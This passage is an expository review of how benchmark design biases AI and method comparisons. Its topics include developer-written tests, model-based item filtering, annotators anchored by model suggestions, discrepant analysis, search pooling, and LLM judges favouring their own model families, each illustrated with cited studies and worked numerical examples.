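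One of the methods, SFMEB, finds genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. It ranked first in 13 of the 15 settings simulated in its own paper. In the 24 settings from the other paper, it came last in 17 and clearly first in 5. The other paper's method, MBCdeg, came last in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. The second pair of papers used real data on cancer patients from the same public archive, and the 34 cancer types in one paper included all ten in the other. Even with this overlap, the choice of data sets had more effect than the choice of competing methods or metrics.

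The method that held up was NEMO, which sorts cancer patients into subtypes. Its developers added its results to a comparison study they had already published, so they had chosen the data and metrics before they had NEMO to favor. This is a single case, and Nießl and colleagues stress that four methods are too few to generalize from. They also found the designs of all four studies sensible and well justified, and saw no sign that anyone had rigged one.

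### How few choices it takes

Impartial authors still have to make choices, and rankings can depend heavily on them. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, re-analyzed a neutral study of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. The original study used 18 data sets. Nießl and colleagues varied four decisions, all of which they considered defensible:

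| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which data sets to include | 9 |
| Which of two accuracy metrics to use | 2 |
| What to do when a method fails to produce a result | 4 |
| How to combine results across data sets | 4 |

Together these give 288 versions of the same study. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four others reached second. The remaining method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, reached third even though it ignores all differences between patients. Ten of the 13 methods came last, or tied for last, in at least one version.

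Researchers are unlikely to try all 288 versions of the benchmark to make a favorite method look good, so Nießl and colleagues simulated a more realistic process. They took the decisions one at a time, and each time kept the option that gave a chosen method its best rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. For 11 of the 13, changing one or two decisions was enough.

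Ranks don't show how close the methods were, so some of these reversals may involve near ties. Most versions also used only eight to ten data sets, which makes the order less stable. But small samples are normal in this literature, and half the comparisons in the survey by Boulesteix and colleagues used five data sets or fewer. The choice of metric and data sets had the most influence, and a team writing its own benchmark controls both.

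### Language models as benchmark writers

Developers increasingly use language models to write test questions. A model tested on a benchmark it wrote may have an advantage similar to the contract team's, if it tends to write the kind of question it can answer.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested this mainly on translation. Each model wrote texts to translate and then graded all the models' translations. The bias was strong enough that every model ranked itself first, regardless of how the other models ranked it. Both the grading and the texts contributed to the bias. Each model wrote in a recognizable style, even when its instructions called for variety, and scored higher on texts in that style. In terms of the formula, the model gave extra weight to the kind of text it translated best. Making the texts more diverse reduced the bias but did not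 remove it.

*SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules that determine which versions of a software package satisfy a given requirement. Models from three companies proposed many of its questions. No model did significantly better on the 60 questions from its own company's models than on the 120 from the other two companies' models. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, at 10 points. Google's Gemini scored 70.0% on the questions from Google's models and 83.9% on the others.

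With so few questions, though, an advantage would have to be roughly 12 points to be statistically significant for a model that is right about 80% of the time. *SemVerBench* therefore rules out a large bias but not one of 5 or 10 points, which is enough to reorder many leaderboards. The subject may also matter, because fixed rules determine whether a version satisfies a requirement, which leaves less room for a model's style than translating a passage does.

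### Progress and expertise

New methods should beat old ones most of the time if research is making progress, so a high win rate is not in itself a sign of bias. Buchka and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the same pairs of methods in neutral studies and in studies run by the newer method's developers. The newer methods won 64.3% of the time in neutral studies, which suggests real progress, since equally good methods would win 50%. The same methods won 94.7% of the time when their developers ran the tests, and progress cannot explain that difference.

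However, the neutral figure may understate the progress. Many of the neutral comparisons come from papers about a third method, and Boulesteix and colleagues had warned that authors give competing methods less attention than their own. Careless comparisons add noise, which pulls any win rate towards 50%. If the newer methods would win 75% of careful neutral comparisons, for example, the gap would be 20 points instead of 30.

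The objection that developers know the task best is harder to answer. In their 2022 experiment, Nießl and colleagues suggested that methods may do worse when other people test them partly because outsiders are less skilled at using them. They accepted that their own results depended on how well they knew each method. Developers may also have built a method for one kind of data, which later researchers then tested on another. If the developers claimed only that it works on the first kind, their original test was fair, and the target population was narrower than the later researchers assumed.

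Developers' expertise can also improve a benchmark. The contract team may know better than any outsider how often lawyers ask about scanned tables, and that knowledge would bring the weights closer to 1. But a law firm would also have this knowledge without seeing the assistant fail, and the team had it before tuning began, so they could have set the proportions then. The bias comes from knowing where the assistant is strong, and writing good questions about contracts doesn't require knowing that.

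### A benchmark of 51 questions

In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) are unusually open about having written the benchmark for their own system. The system, READ, helps a language model answer questions about long financial documents by letting it search the text for words and numbers, list the headings and read any range of lines. They mainly compare it with dense retrieval, which splits the document into chunks, represents each chunk's meaning as a list of numbers, and gives the model the few chunks closest in meaning to the question. All the questions are about one 780-page report on the finances of the Indian state of Gujarat.

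READ answered 58.8% of the 51 questions correctly, and dense retrieval answered 15.7%. The difference is highly statistically significant. BM25, a standard keyword-search method, scored 51.0%, which is not significantly different from READ's score.

The authors checked the reference answers carefully. They used a script to confirm that every figure in an answer appears within a line of the place they cited. It is easy to copy a figure from the wrong column of a wide table and miss the mistake when proofreading, so they also tested sums that each table has to satisfy, such as revenue plus capital equals total. For questions that called for a calculation, they used the script to check that the result did not already appear in the report, and rejected one question because its answer, 40.93, did. They also published their code and the results of every run.

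These checks protect against wrong labels but don't affect the weights, because a question can have a correct answer and still be one that few people would ask.

Tamang and colleagues report that their first version had 25 questions and showed no significant difference between any two systems. They then noticed that no question required picking the right column in a wide table, so they added some that did. When they saw that 31 of the resulting 36 questions drew on pages 2 to 18, they added more from later in the report. They found both gaps by looking at the report, not at any system's scores, and didn't try out the new questions before adding them. But they knew that dense retrieval is weak in both areas, and they describe the result as "one we sought and found, not one we stumbled into".

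Dense retrieval's accuracy fell from 24.0% (6 of 25) to 16.7% (6 of 36) and then to 15.7% (8 of 51) as the benchmark grew, so it apparently got only 2 of the 26 added questions right. The added questions filled real gaps and probably made the benchmark more representative of the report. An outsider might well have added the same ones. But if the first 25 questions had decisively favored READ, the developers might never have looked for gaps, and the significance test doesn't account for that.

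The developers also checked whether they had treated dense retrieval fairly. Giving the model 16 chunks per question instead of 8 raised its score to 35.3%. This may slightly overstate dense retrieval's performance, because it was the best of six configurations on the same 51 questions, and READ still won by 23.5 points. The result is a strong answer to the objection that the rival was untuned, but only for dense retrieval. The developers also tested an agent that could query the chunks repeatedly. It scored 27.5%, and they concluded that READ's advantage comes from its search tools and not from being able to search several times. However, the agent still received 8 chunks per search, and it might have improved with more, since plain dense retrieval with 16 chunks did better than the agent.

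The reported results for each category can be used to test how much the mix of questions affects the scores. The benchmark has 24 lookups, which ask for a single figure from a table, and 6 navigation questions, which ask where something is in the report or what unit it uses. The last row of the table shows the expected scores if there had been 6 lookups and 24 navigation questions, with the other 21 questions unchanged.

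| | READ | BM25 | Dense retrieval, 8 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on lookups | 70.8% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy on navigation | 50.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Score with the published mix | 58.8% | 51.0% | 15.7% |
| Score with the two counts swapped | 51.5% | 52.5% | 28.9% |

READ's lead over dense retrieval falls by almost half but remains large, so this ranking does not depend on Tamang and colleagues' preference for lookups. Its lead over BM25 disappears. Six navigation questions are too few to show that BM25 is better at them, and Tamang and colleagues do not claim that READ beats BM25. BM25 also costs about a third as much per question. Someone choosing between the two would need to know how often readers of such reports ask each kind of question, which the benchmark does not show.

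## When models' answers decide which test items stay

The developers of READ added questions after looking at their document, without first checking how any system would perform on them. Many builders of language-model benchmarks instead run each candidate item on one or more models and drop it if the models answer correctly, a practice called *model-based filtering*.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, and an automatic check ran each one on several leading models. A question went on to human review only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review. The public exam has 2,500 questions.

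They filtered because older benchmarks had become too easy. Leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, which left little room to tell them apart. An item that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so dropping it does not change the differences between models. Another motive is less scientific. According to the blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, people who build benchmarks are often told to make launch scores as low as possible.

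Filtering is reasonable if the aim is to find faults. It causes problems when people read the score as accuracy, or compare models whose answers were used to select the items with models whose answers were not.

### Low scores by design

Suppose a builder runs a model on a pool of questions and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong, so the model scores 0% on the finished benchmark. shash42 points out that a new model of the same quality would be expected to score 70% if the two models' errors were independent. Real models share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but some of it would still not reflect progress.

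Even an unchanged model can score higher than it did at launch, because models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Say a model always solves 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 200 half the time. The filter keeps the 200 it never solves and about 100 of the others that it happened to miss. On a second run, it should get about 50 of those 300 right, or 17%.

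Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on their exam are "partially by design" and attribute the scores above zero to this kind of inconsistency. They also warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The models they tested before release scored between 2.7% and 13.4%.

### One seat on a panel of four

Filtering can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose an industry group builds a benchmark for contract assistants from 400 candidate questions. It tests four assistants, A, B, C and D, on these questions and keeps those that at most one assistant solves.

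When exactly one of B, C and D solves a question, the group keeps it if A fails it and drops it if A solves it. A's answer doesn't affect the other questions. The group keeps those that B, C and D all fail and drops those that two or three of them solve.

Suppose B, C and D all fail 60 of the questions, and for each of another 80, exactly one of the three answers correctly. A fifth assistant, E, is as good as A. Each solves 10 of the 60 and 40 of the 80, but only 20 of those 40 are the same for both. The table shows their scores when A is the fourth panel member and when E is.

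| Fourth seat | Questions kept | A's score | E's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 30% |
| E | 100 | 30% | 10% |

With A on the panel, the benchmark consists of the 60 questions and the 40 that A failed out of the 80. E solves 20 of those 40, so it scores 20 points higher than A even though the two assistants are equally good.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that the effect on the voter can never go the other way. Let *e* be the number of questions that stay only if A votes, and *l* the number that stay only if E votes. A failed all of the first kind and solved all of the second. Giving A's seat to E therefore removes *e* wrong answers from A's record and adds *l* right ones, and neither change can lower an average. If *s* is A's score when E votes and *n* is the number of questions kept when A votes, then A's own vote costs it

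( *e* × *s* + *l* × (1 − *s*) ) / *n*

In the example, that is (20 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.7) / 100, or 20 points. The result holds for any panel, threshold and pool of questions, as long as the same answers are used to filter the questions and to compute the score. In the covariance formula, the filter gives zero weight to questions that its panel tends to answer correctly.

The same argument applies to E, so whichever of the two stays off the panel benefits both from its own absence and from the other's presence. A developer that filters a benchmark with its rivals' models and leaves out its own gets this advantage without writing any slanted questions. Filtering with last year's version of a product similarly lowers that version's score, which makes the new version's improvement look larger.

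### The size of the penalty

The proof gives the direction of the penalty but not its size, so Li estimated the size from stored results on two benchmarks, BigCodeBench and MMLU. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, and its "Hard" subset includes only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved. MMLU-Pro takes many of its questions from MMLU, and its builders removed any question that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li applied these rules to randomly drawn panels and compared each member's scores in two cases, when an outside model replaced that member and when the outside model replaced a different one.

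| Benchmark | Panel size | Cost of a member's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

On BigCodeBench, the penalty shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the panel. It shrank more slowly on MMLU, where a panel eight times as large cut it by a factor of about six. The Hard subset has only 148 tasks, so four points amounts to six of them.

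These figures are based on the same answers that were used in the vote. Developers often run a model again with a different prompt, and the proof then no longer determines the direction of the effect. BigCodeBench has two versions of each task, one with a detailed description and one with a shorter instruction. When panels of eight models voted based on their answers to the detailed version, members lost 4.05 points on that version and 1.24 on the short one. About a third of the penalty carried over to answers that were not used in the filtering.

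Models related to the voters also scored slightly lower. Li compared panels of eight models in which one family, such as Qwen, held four seats with panels in which it held one. When the family held four seats, its models that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, than when it held one. Li had decided in advance to treat any difference under one point as small.

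### MMLU-Pro's panel

Random panels are a simulation, so Li also looked at the questions that MMLU-Pro kept. Five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro's panel had stored results on the original MMLU. On the kept questions, these five did 1.68 points worse than systems of similar overall accuracy that had not been on the panel. Li then checked all 53,130 possible sets of five systems from a comparison group, and none showed so large a loss.

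Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Yi-6B gained 1.06. Yi-6B's gain doesn't contradict the proof, because the stored results came from different runs than the ones used to filter the questions. The evidence was weaker on MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten answer options instead of four. The average loss there was similar, at 1.57 points, but about 14% of comparison groups lost at least as much.

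Li next checked whether the filter had changed the models' ranking. Among the five panel models and 70 unrelated systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs swapped order between the full set of questions and the kept ones. Random subsets of the same size gave 16 to 39 swaps. Most of the excess came from weak systems whose scores the filter had pushed down to the level of guessing, where order is a matter of chance. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs swapped, which is within the range for random subsets.

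The clearest distortion involved systems built on the panel's models. When Li added 79 of these, 36 swaps were statistically significant, and in every one the system that fell behind was built on Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Four of the panel's eight models came from the Llama-2 family.

Li could not attribute all of this to the panel. MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after filtering, and the published benchmark does not distinguish questions the filter removed from those the reviewers removed. Li describes the panel studies as exploratory. They cover two benchmarks and use one stored run per model and format. Li inferred model families from names and drew panels at random, whereas real builders choose theirs. On the published BigCodeBench-Hard, the order of models changed no more than it would on random subsets of the same size. So being on the panel measurably disadvantages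 a model, but there is little sign that it reorders strong, unrelated models.

### Unstable rankings and disputed labels

Five years earlier, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, had found a similar penalty with a different filter. The filter, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. They filtered four language-understanding benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn, then ranked all 18 models on the remaining items.

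Filtering with stronger models left harder items. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. When a model's own pretrained base was the filter, the model dropped several places, except for the weakest, which stayed last. Phang and colleagues note that part of the instability in rankings may come from scores bunching near chance, as Li later found for weak systems on MMLU.

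They also found that the stronger the filter model, the less the five people who had labelled each MNLI item agreed about the items that survived. This problem affects every model's score, since some of these items may be genuinely difficult and others ambiguous or mislabelled.

Filtering out the items a model answers correctly increases the share of mislabelled items. Suppose 3% of the candidates have a wrong label, which the model never matches, and the model answers 80% of the others correctly. The filter keeps all of the mislabelled items but only a fifth of the rest, so wrong labels make up 13% of the benchmark. If the model answers 90% of the others correctly, the share rises to 24%. Human review after the filter can remove some of these items, as the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam tried to do. But Phan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Skarlinski and colleagues concluded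 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions, tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 filtered questions, to which they added 380 unfiltered ones that they hadn't tried on the model. They published scores for the whole set and for the unfiltered part, so readers can calculate the scores on the filtered part. A score of 1 means that every answer was true.

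| Model | 437 filtered questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (the filter model) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The three models are practically tied on the unfiltered questions, but the filter model scores far below the other two on the filtered ones. The paper's best-known finding is that larger models were less truthful, but between the medium-sized GPT-3 and the largest, this holds only on the filtered questions.

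Lin and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had merely found quirks of one model. They replied that GPT-J and its smaller relatives, which they had not used for filtering, also became less truthful with size. Rewording the questions made little difference, and larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with nearly the same wording. The general finding that larger models are less truthful also holds on the unfiltered questions, where the largest GPT-3 did worse than the smallest. But these checks address why models fail, and do not make it fair to compare the model used for filtering with the others. The unfiltered questions are not fully independent of GPT-3 either, because Lin and colleagues wrote them using what they had learned from testing it.

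The filter for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, was milder. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) that each question writer saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if none of the four was wrong. A rule like this cannot change the order of the four models, because each loses a correct answer whenever a writer discards a question. An outside model loses fewer correct answers, because it would have got some of the discarded questions wrong.

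Wei and colleagues used the scores of Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as a "sanity check" on whether their test was hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%, so they concluded that the test was probably hard for leading models in general. The conclusion is fair, but the scores support it less strongly than they appear to, because Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, against 1% for GPT-4o, and was right more often on those it attempted (44.5% against 38.0%). The comparison also cannot show how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score. Measuring that would require a set of unfiltered questions.

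They put the share of faulty questions at about 3%. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) nevertheless cite wrong labels, along with skewed topics and redundant questions, as reasons for building *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question replacement. Haas and colleagues work at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the new version.

### Revising tasks while watching the models

Models can influence a benchmark even when their answers don't formally decide which items stay. For COMPOSITE-STEM, a set of 70 science and mathematics tasks for AI agents, Waters, Nuzzi and Looram (2026) gave the experts who wrote the tasks a live view of how leading models performed on them. The experts then used detailed reports on each run to help them revise the wording and grading criteria over several rounds.

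Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 21.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.6%, Grok 4.20 at 5.7% and GPT-5.4 at 4.3%. Waters and colleagues take the top score as evidence that the benchmark captures abilities "beyond current agent reach". The revisions make this claim hard to judge. Some improved the test by correcting unclear instructions and faulty grading rules. But the experts also used the models to gauge difficulty and to make tasks better at separating strong answers from weak ones, so a task that a model solved easily was more likely to seem to need revision.

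With a fixed voting rule, anyone who has the panel's results can work out which items would have stayed under a different panel. Nobody can do that for an expert's judgment without knowing which models' answers each expert saw and what the expert changed in response. The low scores are also partly due to runs that ended without a valid submission or ran out of turns, which made up more than a third of Claude's failures and over half of Gemini's.

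### Remedies and their limits

A larger panel reduces how much a member's own vote lowers its score, but not how much votes from other models in its family do. In Li's random panels, those other votes lowered a member's score by up to 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and up to 1.26 on MMLU, and the effect did not shrink as panels grew. Choosing panel members from different families reduces this effect, although Li did not test whether it produces a more accurate ranking. Phang and colleagues also suggested combining several filter models. They expected this to take much more computing time and to leave the problem of disputed labels unsolved, since every model they tried had selected items with such labels.

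Builders can also disclose what they did. Li recommends that they name the panel and its families, state the voting rule, including how it handles ties, and keep every member's result on every item. Anyone who compares models on the benchmark should report panel members separately from the rest. These steps take little work and show readers which scores to distrust, but they do not correct them. They also depend on knowing which models are related, and developers do not always reveal this.

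Keeping an unfiltered sample lets the builder correct for the filter's effect on scores. Before running the filter, the builder sets aside a random sample of the candidates and later scores every model on it. Suppose the filter keeps 30% of the candidates, and a model gets 20% of those and 95% of the rest right. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 95%, or 72.5%. Most of the sample will be easy for strong models, so it needs to be large to separate them. It also represents only the candidates, which may be a poor sample of the target population. The private questions that Phan and colleagues hold back can reveal that a developer trained on the public exam, but they can't be used for this correction because they came through the same filter.

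Finally, builders can select items with one group of models and score another. Li describes a 2026 study by Zheng and Yang that divided models by owner, used one half to select the items and scored only the other half. No model is then scored on items that its own answers helped select. A related model's answers may still have helped select them, however, because many companies release models built on someone else's. To score every model, the builder has to repeat the procedure with the halves reversed. That produces two different sets of items, and scores from one are not directly comparable with scores from the other.

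## When the system's outputs influence the labels and the grading

A system's answers can affect which responses count as correct even if they were not used to select the items. This happens when the people who write the labels or grade open-ended responses see the system's answers first, or hand the work to a related model.

### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

Labelling by hand is slow, so many teams have a language model propose labels and ask people to approve or correct them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and hired 410 online workers, who produced over 7,000 annotations.

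Most of the work used 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community partners had drawn up 20 labels for the quotes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three applied it. One group worked unaided. Three groups saw labels GPT-4 had suggested, either listed under the quote, listed with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Another group saw suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1 70B.

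Without suggestions, 40% of workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's. With GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, and telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not reduce it. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, compared with 19 for workers who saw GPT-4's list.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. On one label, "Health Education & Support", its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from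 the labels.

The increase in F1 is no evidence that GPT-4 is good at the task, because F1 would have risen just as much if the suggestions had been plausible but wrong. Workers may still have accepted the suggestions because they were good. Carelessness probably doesn't explain why they accepted them, since workers with suggestions failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others. Unaided workers often disagreed with each other, and some of the assisted labels may well be better than theirs. The effect may be larger or smaller in other settings, because the task was deliberately ambiguous and specialists might reject more suggestions than online workers do.

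### Reviewing only the disagreements

A team can also label every item without a model's help, then use the system later when correcting mistakes in the labels. Suppose the contract team has 1,000 contracts, each with a yes/no label for whether it renews automatically, and 95% of the labels are right. The assistant and its rival are both 80% accurate, and their errors are independent of each other and of the errors in the labels. Both score 77% against these labels.

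The team then reviews the contracts where its assistant disagrees with the label. The reviewer sees both answers and corrects every label that was wrong. But in a fifth of the cases where the assistant was wrong, the reviewer finds its answer convincing and changes the correct label to match it.

| Original label | Assistant's answer | Contracts | Result of the review | Assistant marked correct |
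|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 760 | No review | 760 |
| Right | Wrong | 190 | Reviewer wrongly changes 38 labels | 38 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Reviewer corrects all 40 labels | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | No review | 10 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 848 |

The assistant now scores 84.8%. The rival scores 77.1%, because nobody reviewed the contracts where it disagreed with the label. The two systems are equally accurate, but their scores differ by almost 8 points. A check of overall label quality would not reveal the problem, because the labels have improved slightly, from 95.0% right to 95.2%.

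A more careful reviewer would narrow the gap but not close it. Even if the reviewer never made a mistake, the assistant would score 81.0% and the rival 79.4%. The remaining difference comes from the 10 contracts where the assistant and the label are wrong in the same way, which nobody checks because they are scored as correct.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis, or discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an established but imperfect one, then run a third test, the "resolver", only on patients whose two results disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests when no perfect standard exists, reports that researchers typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on evidence in laboratory medicine, also uses it as an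 example of how bias enters a study.

Looking into disagreements is still useful for finding out what went wrong. In the *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, laboratories ran further independent tests when the panel disagreed with the comparison method and enough of the sample was left. They published the results but did not use them to recalculate the panel's performance.

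If the contract team knows from a separate check that a share *q* of its labels is right, it can also correct the scores without changing any labels. A system with true accuracy *a* is marked correct when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong. For yes/no questions, its measured score is therefore *m* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), which gives

*a* = ( *m* + *q* − 1 ) / ( 2*q* − 1 )

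With *m* at 77% and *q* at 95%, the formula gives 0.72 / 0.90, or 80%, for both systems. The systematic review describes similar corrections for medical tests. The formula requires the system's errors to be independent of the errors in the labels, so it fails once the system has influenced the labels.

Another option is to review the disagreements of every system in the comparison. With a perfect reviewer, the assistant and the rival would both score 80.2%. A third system of the same quality added after the review would score 79.9%.

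### Judging pools in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have a similar problem with systems that arrive late. They need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but no one can read a whole collection. Random sampling doesn't help much because relevant documents are rare. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an account of the search evaluation TREC-COVID, notes that a random sample small enough to judge would usually be expected to contain no relevant documents.

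TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organized by NIST, therefore introduced *pooling*. The organizers collect the documents that selected systems rank near the top for each query, and human assessors judge only those. According to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), scoring treats every unjudged document as irrelevant. If a later system finds a relevant document that none of the earlier ones returned, it gets no credit for it.

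*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) estimates how much this matters for six families of search models. For each family in turn, it marks as irrelevant the documents that only that family found, as if the family had been introduced after the judging. The table shows how many pairs of systems changed order on four collections, and the largest loss in nDCG@10, which rates the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

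| Collection | Pairs that changed order | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
| NQ | 0 | 0.008 |

The harm was smallest on NQ, where different families mostly found the same documents. The paper proposes judging the new documents whenever a new system arrives, using a language model as the assessor to keep costs down. This removed all 19 changes of order, but that result was almost guaranteed because judging the missing documents restores the original pool.

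Pooling has one clear advantage over the contract team's review, because assessors can judge a document without being swayed by a system's answer. They don't need to know which system returned the document or whether any system ranked it highly.

### Models that write the answer key

When a language model writes a benchmark, it usually writes the labels too. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps the model that wrote them. Seven models each wrote a mathematics benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark, then took all the benchmarks. To adjust for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the group's average score, then compared this ratio with the same ratio on human-written benchmarks.

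On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics benchmark and 0.058 higher on its own language benchmark. If the group averaged 60%, an increase of 0.103 would equal about 6 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then measured how much the model's labels, choice of topics and writing style each contributed to the bias. When a model supplied only the labels, for questions that people had written, its ratio still rose by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language. Topics and style had much smaller effects. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language. These shares are approximate, because the three effects add up to more than the bias they are meant to explain, and because Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators to measure the effect of topics.

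A model that labels a question incorrectly tends to give the same wrong answer when tested, and that answer is marked correct. These cases are like the 10 contracts that nobody reviewed, except that a model repeats its own errors far more often than two independent sources make the same error.

To reduce the bias, Yuan and colleagues had the models reword each other's questions and revise their labels after seeing the other models' answers. They then combined the seven benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results matched the group's. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. These labels depend less on any single model, but they still depend on the seven as a group, including any mistakes that most of them share.

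The translation experiments by Xu and colleagues had no answer key, so they can separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of grading the translations. They ranked three models on translation into English from four languages with little training data, such as Bemba. When an unrelated metric graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on texts it had written than on texts by the other two. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, its advantage was 0.26 to 0.55 places.

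The bias was much smaller when the models wrote the texts in English. For open-ended questions in English and Korean, it was near zero for only two of the three models, although Xu and colleagues describe it as near zero. The third model, GPT-4.1, ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the others ranked it in both languages, almost the same as its bias in Bemba.

### Models that grade their relatives

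Developers often use a language model, called a *judge*, to grade open-ended answers. It is hard to tell whether a judge is biased toward models from its own family, because those models' answers may be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for those of related models. Models from four open families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers from different families. No judge saw its own answers, so any preference for its own family was for a related model. Each pair appeared in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total.

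The obvious test is to compare the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the family being judged the same and changed the judge. If *P*(*j*, *f*) is the average support that a judge from family *j* gives to answers from family *f*, the lift for family *f* is

lift = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other three judges

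| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Lift | Obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

Qwen's and Yi's judges raised their own families' scores by the same amount, but the obvious test for bias made Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair. The test mostly measured the quality of the families' answers, which had a correlation of 0.95 with its results. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

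Awuni and colleagues also collected verdicts from people who could not see which model wrote each answer. Accounting for these verdicts did not reduce the judges' preference. The average lift was 6.7 points, larger than 8 of the 9 gaps between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a model as judge. The experiment did not re-rank the leaderboard, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

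*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, also held the answers fixed. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked its own higher than the other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested that can process both images and text.

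*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, checked whether each judge reported fewer failures for its own model family than for others. It found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone, which is evidence against large distortions in that benchmark. But the check resembles the obvious test, which made Yi's judge look fair, so it could miss a judge's preference for its own family if that family's answers were weaker.

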